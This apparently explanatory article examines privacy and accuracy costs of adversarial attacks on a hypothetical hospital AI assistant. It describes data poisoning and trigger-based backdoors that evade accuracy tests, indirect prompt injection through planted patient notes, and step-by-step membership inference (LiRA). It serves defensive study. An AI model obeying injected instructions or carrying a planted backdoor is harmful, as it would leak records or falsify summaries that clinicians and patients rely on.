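# Privacy and Utility Costs of Adversarial Attacks on AI Systems

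## What the attacks target and how the damage is measured

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system leak data or behave wrongly. Attackers can tamper with its training data, manipulate the inputs it receives in use, or query it repeatedly. These attacks exploit the way machine learning works, whereas a thief with a stolen password can copy a hospital's database whether or not it is connected to an AI system. A program that learns from data will also learn from bad data, and it may keep traces of its training data that someone can later recover.

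*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, dates the foundations of research on these attacks to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to a message could get spam past a filter. Interest spread after 2014, once researchers found that changes too small to see could make the best image-recognition programs misread a picture. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), supplies much of the field's vocabulary. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to obtain private information, make the system produce wrong outputs, or stop other people from using it. For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse, where the attacker tries to get round the owner's restrictions. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*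 (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives hospital examples of the first three aims: leaked health records, altered medical care, and staff who cannot reach the records they need.

### A hospital assistant, from data to daily use

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its doctors and nurses on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The hospital trains the model on old patient records, and the assistant looks up current ones. Real hospitals already use both methods. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens from NYU Langone Health's patient records, mixed with 627 billion from the internet. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers et al., 2026) describes Stanford Medicine's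 ChatEHR, which copies a patient's record into the model's input when a clinician asks about it. Its users ran 23,000 sessions in the first three months.

The hospital starts by collecting data, and anyone who can write into its sources can attempt data poisoning by placing harmful examples in the training data. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes its answers in a few chosen cases, such as questions about the side effects of one drug. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model still performs well on clean inputs, so standard accuracy tests miss the backdoor, as Tekeste and colleagues point out. The hospital may also acquire a backdoor by buying a model that somebody has already tampered with, even if it never handles a poisoned record itself.

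In the next step, training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the data. Ideally, the weights mostly capture general medicine, but they may also store specific training examples in a way that allows information about them to be recovered. This is called memorisation. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and a sore knee merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training records. A correct guess about a patient therefore doesn't prove a leak, since the model may have relied on general medical knowledge.

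Several attacks go after memorised data:

- **Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so in the simplest version the attacker feeds in a record and guesses "yes" if the error falls below some threshold. This can sound harmless, but if the training set came from a study of a rare disease, as in an example from Vassilev and colleagues, membership reveals the diagnosis.
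- **Extraction** means getting a model to output its training data word for word or nearly so. The attacker typically supplies an opening, collects many continuations, and then has to sort real text from invented text. Membership inference can help with the sorting.
- **Reconstruction** means working backwards to an input from something computed from it. If several hospitals train a model jointly, they may keep their records at home and share only gradients, the corrections to the weights that each batch of records implies. An attacker who sees the gradients can sometimes recover the records.

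Once the assistant is in daily use, the attacker can target its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model err, such as a chest scan with changes that no radiologist would notice. Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, so text that should only be data can act as a command. The hospital's developers begin each session with instructions, such as to discuss only the patient whose chart is open, and the clinician's question and the patient's record follow in the same stream of text.

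Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developers'. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in a web page, email or document that the system reads, and it may obey them as if they came from its user. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) outlines how this could happen in a hospital, based on a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot. Someone plants an instruction in a patient's notes. When a different clinician later makes a routine request for a summary, the summary falsely suggests that the patient has some condition.

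These attacks can also make one another easier, as when poisoning aids membership inference. However, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also cites a case of interference, in which a backdoor made the model harder to copy.

### Data in the weights and data within reach

The model's weights contain patient information if the hospital trained on it. So do the charts, documents, email and chat history that the assistant can reach while running, and any memory it keeps between sessions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and pastes them into the model's input. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026), a guide based on the US health-privacy law, lists other copies that are easy to overlook, including the search index, usage logs and the datasets that engineers keep for testing.

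When a hospital's model leaks training data from its weights, the attacker gets a mixture of genuine and made-up text, possibly years old. Nobody can inspect the weights to list the patients in them, and the hospital cannot limit a user to one patient's data, so anyone allowed to query the model can query all of it. If a patient asks the hospital to remove her record, the reliable way is to retrain the model without it, either from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Quicker methods only approximate this.

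When an assistant leaks data it can access while running, the text is current and exact. A user may be able to get a whole passage just by asking for it, even though the developers meant the assistant only to summarise. The remedies are familiar, though. The hospital can delete the document or stop the assistant from opening it for this user. The damage is also limited to what the assistant can access, which may be one chart at a time or a whole mailbox.

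*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) also lists leaked training data separately from leaked reference documents and leaked user inputs. The categories overlap somewhat, because membership inference also works against a collection of reference documents, and if the hospital later trains on its chat logs, data the assistant could previously only access ends up in the weights. Still, an experiment on memorisation gives little information about whether an assistant will forward somebody's chart, and vice versa.

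### What the attacker knows and controls

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can only send queries and read the answers. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and the training data. Researchers make this strong assumption mostly to measure the worst case, although anyone can download the weights of an openly released model. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the weights but not the training data.

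An attacker's control is separate from their knowledge of the model. Someone who can write to a patient's chart may know nothing about the model and still be in a good position to carry out indirect prompt injection.

| Attack | Access it typically needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Queries, plus the record in question | Knowledge that a person was in the training data |
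| Extraction | Queries, often many | Passages of training text |
| Reconstruction | Gradients, weights or other values computed from the data | Some or all of a person's record |
| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | Worse answers, in general or in chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Control of some training data or of the model, and later of an input | Chosen behaviour whenever the trigger appears |
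| Adversarial example | Control of an input; the weights help | A wrong answer on that input |
| Direct prompt injection | A user's access | Forbidden outputs, or data from the session |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of something the system will read | Another user's data, or a false output |

The access may be hard to get. Nagaraja and Bahsi split every attack path into preconditions, execution and impact, and an experiment that assumes the preconditions are met measures only the execution. Its success rate is the chance of success once the attacker has a foothold, which may be much higher than an outsider's chance of completing the whole attack. The result also depends on what the attacker already knows about the victim. Someone who has half of a patient's history can usually get more out of a model than someone who knows only her age, but also has less left to learn.

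### Measuring success and damage

Utility is how well a system does its job, usually measured by accuracy (the share of answers that are right) and task completion (the share of assigned jobs finished correctly). Systems make errors even when nobody is attacking them. Shah and colleagues estimated that a ChatEHR summary contains an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). The damage from an attack is the drop in performance from this kind of baseline, so a system's accuracy under attack means little without its accuracy when it is not under attack.

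Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated conditions, and it depends considerably on those conditions. If an injection succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Studies also differ in what they let the attacker know and do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that results in this field routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions and methods.

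Membership inference attacks should be measured by two numbers: the true positive rate, which is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other records that it flags by mistake. Suppose an attacker holds 20,000 patient records, and the hospital trained on exactly half of them. A careless attack flags 60% of the records that were in training and 40% of those that were not. Its accuracy is 60%, but 4,000 of the 10,000 records it flags were not in training. A cautious attack flags only 101 records, 100 of which were in training. Its accuracy is about 50.5%, barely better than tossing a coin, but the attacker can be nearly certain that any given flagged record was in training.

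Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or less, instead of average accuracy. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, has the same weakness as accuracy. It equals the chance that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Based only on their yes-or-no answers, the careless attack has an AUC of 0.6 and the cautious one about 0.505, so AUC ranks the careless attack higher even though the cautious one is the greater threat to those 100 patients.

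A test with equal numbers of members and non-members can make an attack look more dependable than it would be in practice. If only 100 of 10,100 records had been in the training data, the cautious attack, with its rates unchanged, would flag on average one member and one non-member. But a low average can hide serious harm to one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes a defence that leaks one training example completely and still passes the usual tests, including those that report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

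### Three costs

One harm an attack can do is expose private data. The number of records exposed only partly measures this harm, which also depends on how sensitive the information is and how sure the attacker can be that it is true. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that revealing a patient's HIV status is far riskier than revealing a low white blood cell count.

Attacks can also make a system less useful, which is a separate harm from the loss of privacy. The system may suggest wrong diagnoses, write unreliable summaries, or leave tasks undone. A single attack can cause both harms, as when a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out a patient's chart and also botch the summary.

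The third loss is the usefulness that the hospital gives up for protection. Adding noise during training makes individual records harder to infer, but *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) observes that it lowers accuracy. Differential privacy formalises this idea by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a computation's output. The hospital can also keep records away from the model altogether, which leaves the assistant with less information about the patients. Making a model resistant to adversarial examples may also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Unlike the other two losses, this one occurs every day, whether or not anybody attacks. Switching the assistant off would bring the hospital's losses from attacks on it to zero, so counting only the attacks a defence stopped leaves out the usefulness lost to it.

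Evidence about this damage comes from several kinds of work. Proofs establish what must or cannot happen if their assumptions hold. Experiments on models with known training data can measure how often an attack is right, because researchers can check its results against that data. Tests on production models, which companies offer to the public with safeguards, show whether an attack gets past those safeguards. Incident reports show that a failure occurred in a deployed system, but not how common such failures are. Measurements of real-world attacks give some idea of how often people attempt them.

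## What can be proved about leakage and corruption

A proof can sometimes show that a defence will hold against attacks nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Differential privacy is the main example.

### A limit on membership inference

Suppose the hospital trains its model twice, once on all its records and once with a single patient's record left out. Training involves chance, since the algorithm shuffles the records and may add random noise, so either dataset could lead to many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of probabilities to be close. In the standard definition, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give it in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set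 S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can raise the probability of an outcome to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. The allowance has to be tiny because a method that picked one of N patients at random and published her whole record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N. Practitioners therefore often choose a δ well below 1/N.

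The limit on membership inference follows almost immediately. An attacker who holds a patient's record inspects the model and answers "yes, she was in the training data" or "no". Let S be the set of models that would make this attacker answer yes. If her record was in the training data, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate, and if it wasn't, the probability of S is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

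true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds for any attacker, including one with unlimited computing power who already knows every other record in the dataset.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, so the attacker catches at most about 0.27% of members, compared with 0.1% by blind guessing. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second inequality, true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ). This bound never exceeds 100%, but at ε = 8 it still allows the attacker to catch up to 99.97% of members.

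A training method usually satisfies a whole range of (ε, δ) pairs at once, so quoting only one leaves out most of the guarantee. Gomez and colleagues analyzed an image classifier trained at δ = 0.00001 and ε = 8, a level at which researchers do publish models. It was trained with DP-SGD, the usual private training algorithm, which limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. At a false positive rate of 10%, the single pair allows a true positive rate above 99.9%, but the full analysis lowers that limit to 61%.

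They propose reporting a different number, μ. Telling whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard bell curve centred on 0 or the same curve centred on μ. For this classifier μ is 1.57, so an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of at most about 6%. The table compares the two ways of reading ε at that false positive rate, with δ = 0.00001. The last column uses the conversions that Gomez and colleagues give for methods that add bell-curve noise.

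| ε | Most members an attacker can catch, from the pair alone | Most members an attacker can catch, from the full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |

The same limits apply to reconstruction if the false positive rate is replaced with the attacker's chance of guessing the record without seeing the model. At ε = 1, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of guessing a patient's record could raise that chance to at most 0.27%.

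The US Census Bureau faced this reporting problem when it announced ε = 19.61 for the population counts used to redraw electoral districts after the 2020 census. Critics understandably asked whether this protected anyone. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) analyzed the guarantee from which the Bureau had calculated that figure. At a false positive rate of 1%, it limits attackers as much as a pure guarantee (one with δ = 0) of ε = 4.25 would. This is much stronger protection than 19.61 suggests, though it still allows a true positive rate of about 70%.

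A small ε can also mislead by overstating the protection, depending on what counts as one record. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) point out that applying the definition requires answers to the messy privacy questions it was supposed to avoid, including which datasets count as neighbours. If the hospital treats each clinical note as a record, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 40 for a patient with 40 notes. The guarantee also covers only what the model learned in training, not what the assistant may reveal from a chart it has open.

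### Why an accurate model may need to memorise

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. This hurts performance more when the model needs to learn from single records, and *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that models often do.

Feldman's definition of memorisation concerns labels, the answers a model should give, such as diagnoses. A model has memorised an example's label if, over many training runs, it usually gets the example right when trained with it and usually gets it wrong when trained without it. More precisely, the memorisation score is the difference between the two probabilities of a right answer, and a score above some threshold, such as 0.5, counts as memorisation.

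Most categories are mixtures of many smaller groups. Patients with pneumonia, for example, include a few common types and very many unusual ones. In a training set of n patients, many groups will therefore appear exactly once. Some of these patients belong to groups so rare that another member will probably never appear, and learning their diagnosis gains nothing. Others belong to groups that make up about one in n of all patients, and learning from that one patient may improve the model's answers for everyone like her. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it came from, so an algorithm can't learn the useful cases without also memorising the useless ones, including some with wrong labels.

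Feldman quantifies this with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common one, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. Each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds an average of 0.47/50,000 to its error rate, so failing to fit all of them would add about 8 percentage points. If there are ten equally common classes, an algorithm that guesses still gets a few right, so this adds about 7 points to its error rate, on top of the 15% error of even the best possible algorithm.

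The result depends on several assumptions. The algorithm must be unable to infer the one-off patient's diagnosis from the other records, and it must have no prior information about which groups are common. Learning about one member of a group must help with the others. A substantial part of the population must also belong to groups with a frequency of around one in n, because otherwise not memorising adds negligible error. The first assumption seems the most doubtful for the hospital, because a language model trained on a great deal of medical text may diagnose the unusual patient correctly without having been trained on her record.

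Where the assumptions hold, privacy and accuracy conflict directly. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would guess her diagnosis correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, adding her record can raise this to at most about 27%, so the model cannot memorise her label in Feldman's sense. The loss of accuracy falls mostly on people in small groups, since the model can learn about common conditions from many patients. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy private training actually loses.

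Some direct evidence supports the theory. In follow-up work on standard image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. They also found pairs of similar-looking, unusual images where the model classified the test image correctly largely because it had memorised the training image. However, the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* considers it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Memorising a diagnosis is also very different from reciting a patient's notes. Feldman's main theorem covers only memorising the diagnosis, although later work proves that, for some kinds of data, the most accurate models must store information about whole examples.

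### How much corrupted data a learner can withstand

Many learning algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy even if nearly half the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025). Deliberate errors are far more damaging because the attacker can concentrate them where they matter.

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* proves a limit on how much corrupted data a learning algorithm can tolerate. In the paper's model, each training example has a fixed chance of coming from an attacker, who knows the right answers and the state of the algorithm and may submit anything. The algorithm must keep its error rate on clean data below a target, written here as t because the paper's symbol, ε, has a different meaning in differential privacy. No algorithm can guarantee this once the corrupted share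 of the data reaches t/(1 + t). For a target of 5%, this is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

A simplified version of the proof uses hospital records. Suppose a combination of drugs is either safe or dangerous, and 500 of 10,000 clean records concern it. The attacker adds 500 records about the same combination with the opposite answer. The learner now has 500 records for each answer, and it would have exactly the same data if the truth were reversed and the attacker had planted the other 500. Whichever answer it gives, it will be wrong in one of the two situations, and it will then err on 5% of clean cases. The attacker has corrupted 500 of 10,500 records, or 4.8%. Neither more computing power nor more data with the same proportions would help the learner.

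The learner could reduce this error by tossing a coin each time someone asks about the drugs, which would make it wrong half the time instead of possibly always. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomising answers can in general halve the unavoidable error, and gave an algorithm that does so with a reasonable amount of data. An error target of 5% then becomes unreachable only when about 9.1% of the data is corrupt. Random answers about drug safety would be unacceptable in a hospital assistant, but Blanc also showed that a learner with fixed answers can do about as well if no single case makes up a noticeable share of the data.

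Some attackers, such as someone with write access to the hospital's database, can see the whole dataset before choosing which records to corrupt. A learner with fixed answers may then have an error of up to twice the corrupted share, so corrupting 2.5% of the records is enough to make it miss a 5% target.

These figures suggest that attackers who control well under 1% of a hospital's data cannot raise its model's average error rate by much, but a backdoor can do harm while barely changing that average. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one of every million ordinary questions, answering every question that contains it wrongly raises the model's error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. Kearns and Li make two observations that describe a backdoor quite well. A learner can ignore extremely rare examples because they add a negligible amount of error, and the attacker may submit examples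 that would never occur naturally.

The attacker's job is also easier when the false lesson is about a phrase that nobody uses, because no honest records contradict it. In the drug example, the attacker had to match 500 honest records. Here, the number of poisoned examples required depends on how many the model needs to learn the association, which the theorem does not specify. In one experiment on language models, 250 documents were enough. Feldman's argument also suggests that an algorithm tuned to learn from rare, odd examples will probably learn from the attacker's too.

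Differential privacy offers some protection against poisoning because it limits the influence of any single record, poisoned or not. At ε = 1 and ignoring δ, one poisoned record can make a bad outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. For 250 poisoned records, the limit rises to e^250, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

### Whether resisting altered inputs must cost accuracy

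Attackers who can't reach the training data may still alter an input, and the hospital can train its model to resist such changes. The usual method, adversarial training, repeatedly searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the altered input. Models trained this way often do worse on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which this loss is unavoidable.

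Each input in their problem belongs to one of two classes, say healthy and ill, and has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. The strong feature, like a visible sign on a scan, points to the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is mostly random, with a slight lean towards the right class. A single weak feature is of little use, but averaging 10,000 of them gives an accuracy above 99%, even if each has a lean of only 0.03 against random variation of about 1. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean, so that the weak features together point just as reliably to the wrong class. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the same change hardly affects it.

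Any classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs must follow the weak features at least four times out of five when they disagree with the strong one, because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier errs in at most 1%. If an attacker reverses the weak features, the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right look exactly like ordinary disagreements. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19%. The remaining 5% don't raise this limit, since every feature in them now points the wrong way. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can keep at most 76% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attacker. Collecting more data doesn't change these limits.

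One objection is that people read scans accurately and aren't fooled by invisible changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some tests, perhaps because models use fragile features that people ignore. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem that has a perfectly accurate and robust solution, and shows that adversarial training can still reduce accuracy if there is too little data.

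The right answers in their problem form a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number. Most inputs are exactly whole numbers, so ordinary training can do well by fitting a straight line through a few of them. Adversarial training requires the answer to stay the same when an input moves slightly, so the model has to fit flat steps from the start. With 40 examples, the adversarially trained model fits the staircase badly and is less accurate than the ordinary model, but with 25,000 it fits the staircase well and is more accurate.

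They found a similar trend on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small real images, where the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarially trained models narrowed as the training set grew. They extrapolated that enough data would close the gap, although it didn't close in their experiments. Extra unlabelled data also helped. In the staircase problem, they removed most of the loss by using an ordinary model to label additional inputs and then training a robust model on them.

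More data does not reliably solve the problem, though. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple problems additional data first widens the gap and only later begins to shrink it. If ordinary accuracy comes from what *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) calls shortcut correlations, such as marks left by the scanner used for the sickest patients, a robust model may have to give up some of that accuracy however much data it has. Enough data therefore removes the conflict in some cases but not others, and the hospital has no theorem for determining which case applies to its scans.

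### From worst cases to actual risk

The privacy theorems limit what an attacker can achieve, but a real attack may achieve far less. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) analysed a simple classifier trained with noise on a standard test dataset. Their most refined analysis gave an upper bound on ε of 10, and their crudest gave 8,421. The model and its leakage were the same in both cases, so most of the larger number reflected the crudeness of the analysis. They then attacked the model and correctly identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. By the membership inequality, this implies an ε of at least about 0.44. The true value therefore lies between 0.44 and 10, but the low end offers little reassurance because the attack was a basic one.

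The theorems about corruption and robustness, by contrast, show that some problem exists on which every learner fails, and the researchers designed those problems to be as hard as possible. A hospital whose data is 4.8% corrupt has no general guarantee of staying below 5% error, but it might lose almost no accuracy if the attacker is clumsy or the bad records contradict each other.

The proofs also assume that the attacker has access. Kearns and Li assume an attacker who already controls part of the training data, and Tsipras and colleagues assume one who can adjust every feature of an input. The proofs don't give the probability that such a person exists, gets into the hospital's systems and attempts an attack.

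## Experiments on telling who was in the training data

Differential privacy limits how well membership inference can work. Without that limit, researchers have to attack a model to find out what it leaks. They typically train the model on a known set of records, hold back similar records, and count how often an attack correctly identifies which group a record came from.

### A strong test, step by step

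The simplest attack measures the model's error on a record, called the loss, and takes a low loss as a sign that the record was in the training data. But a discharge note full of stock phrases will have a low loss under any model, and a note about a rare tropical infection may have a high loss even under a model that trained on it. A good test has to compare the loss with what it would have been if the model had not trained on the record.

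In 2017, Reza Shokri and co-authors trained "shadow models" to imitate the model under attack. They knew what data had gone into each imitation, so they could train a second program to recognise how a model's outputs differ on data it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues later developed the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which gives each record its own baseline. Both groups tested their attacks on Texas-100, a set of patient records. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) collects figures for both attacks. The 2017 attack caught 86% of the records that were in the training data but wrongly flagged about 39% of those that were not, while LiRA caught 33% and wrongly flagged only 0.1%.

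Suppose an attacker has a patient's note and wants to know whether the hospital's model trained on it. LiRA works as follows:

1. The attacker collects records like the hospital's, adds the note, and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the collection. About half of the models therefore train on the note.
2. The attacker measures every reference model's loss on the note, which gives one group of losses from models that saw it and another from models that didn't.
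3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The attacker measures the hospital model's loss on the note and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the note was in the training data. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and fewer members caught.

The ratio, adapted from Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, is

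Λ = f(x; μ_in, σ_in) / f(x; μ_out, σ_out)

where x is the hospital model's score on the note and f is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. For example, the reference models might have an average loss of 2.8 if they saw the note and 3.0 if they didn't, with a spread of 0.2 in both groups. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2.7, the ratio is about 2.7, so this result is 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the note. That is fairly weak evidence. For the note full of stock phrases, the two curves might be almost identical, and the ratio would stay near 1 however low the loss.

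The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that if the two curves are accurate, no other test based on the same score identifies more members at the same false positive rate. But to get accurate curves, the attacker needs similar data, knowledge of how the hospital trained its model, and enough computing power to repeat the training dozens or hundreds of times.

### Large models that read each text once

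The computation required kept researchers from using LiRA on sizeable language models. They used weaker attacks instead, which often did no better than guessing, and nobody knew whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights), on text from the web.

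In the main experiment, each model was trained on every text once, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio. LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and its AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. More reference models would probably not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%. LiRA could do better after a single pass when the ratio of data to parameters was different. Its AUC was 0.753 for one model trained on about a million texts instead of the recommended seven million.

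Repetition also increased leakage. The attack on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after the model had trained on its whole dataset once. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design on half the texts twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first, so the repetition did not help an attacker who needed to be nearly certain about individual texts.

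Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it scored highest for one model, 713 were in the training data, while guessing would have found about 500. Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model would produce the next 50 tokens of these texts when given the first 50. For the training text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted, so a hospital can't use one test in place of the other.

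A billion parameters is small by current standards, and it isn't clear how these results extend to much larger models. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset at 8.3 million texts and increased only the model's size, the larger models leaked more.

### Why earlier attacks seemed to work

From 2023 onwards, several papers reported much better results against released language models, with AUCs of up to about 0.8. Most of these results came from a flawed test. The researchers didn't know exactly what the models had trained on, so they treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and texts published afterwards as non-members. One dataset compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 or later. A model trained in between will predict the text of an article about a 2014 hurricane better than that of one about a 2023 film award, even if neither article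 was in its training data.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by attacking the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and a separate test set from the same sources. They tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every source except computer code. On biomedical papers, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.559.

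Part of the explanation is that the models were trained on an enormous amount of text roughly once. Another is that "member" is a blurry category for text. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen biomedical papers also appeared somewhere in the training data. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues changed a few words of a training text, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member, although it still contained nearly all the same information. If a clinician copies most of a note into the next visit's record and only one of the two is in the training data, knowing which one may matter little to the patient, because most of the note's information is in both.

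Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, checked six of the datasets with mismatched dates, which more than ten papers had used. They trained a simple classifier to separate supposed members from non-members using only word counts, without consulting a language model. It often beat the published attacks. The criticism is more convincing because Meeus had led one of the two papers that introduced this way of testing. The attacks may have detected some memorisation, but their scores on these datasets can't show that they did.

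### Proving that a model used someone's data

Researchers have also proposed using membership inference as evidence in disputes, for example when an author suspects that a company trained on her books, or a hospital suspects that a software supplier trained on its records. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such evidence fails because nobody can establish the false positive rate for a production model.

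The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test would have flagged the disputed record if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring this rate would mean retraining the model many times without that record. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and it would be too expensive even if they did.

Trying the test on other records known to be outside the training data is no substitute, because the false positive rate can differ between records. Suppose that models trained without the disputed note still have a low loss on it half the time, by chance, but always have a high loss on other unseen notes. The test would then have a false positive rate of 50% on the disputed note, even though it never gives a false positive on the others.

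Testing a whole dataset at once partly solves the problem, because many weak signals add up. If training lowers the loss on a note by a tenth of the standard deviation across notes, a test on one note is nearly useless, with an AUC of about 0.53. But the average loss on 10,000 training notes would differ from the average on 10,000 comparable unseen notes by about seven standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. Pratyush Maini and co-authors proposed tests of this kind for language models in 2024 and suggested that an author could use unpublished drafts as the unseen texts.

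Zhang and colleagues object that drafts differ from finished work, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, a model trained without her novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to the rejected names, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites that use the name.

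The second objection mostly doesn't apply to hospital records, since few people discuss them online. If the hospital chose at random which half of its records to give the supplier, it could later compare how the supplier's model performs on the two halves. A difference would be good evidence that the supplier had trained on the half it received, though not that it had trained on any particular patient's record.

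Zhang and colleagues also endorse planting a random string in the data before the data is collected. For example, the owner could add a random nine-digit number and later rank the model's loss on it among the losses on all possible nine-digit numbers. If the model never saw the number, it has a 1% chance of ranking in the lowest 1%, so the false positive rate is known without retraining.

### When a membership test is a threat

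A privacy attacker doesn't need to convince a court, but does need answers that are reliable enough to use. Jebreel and colleagues propose five conditions that must all hold before membership inference is a genuine threat to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories:

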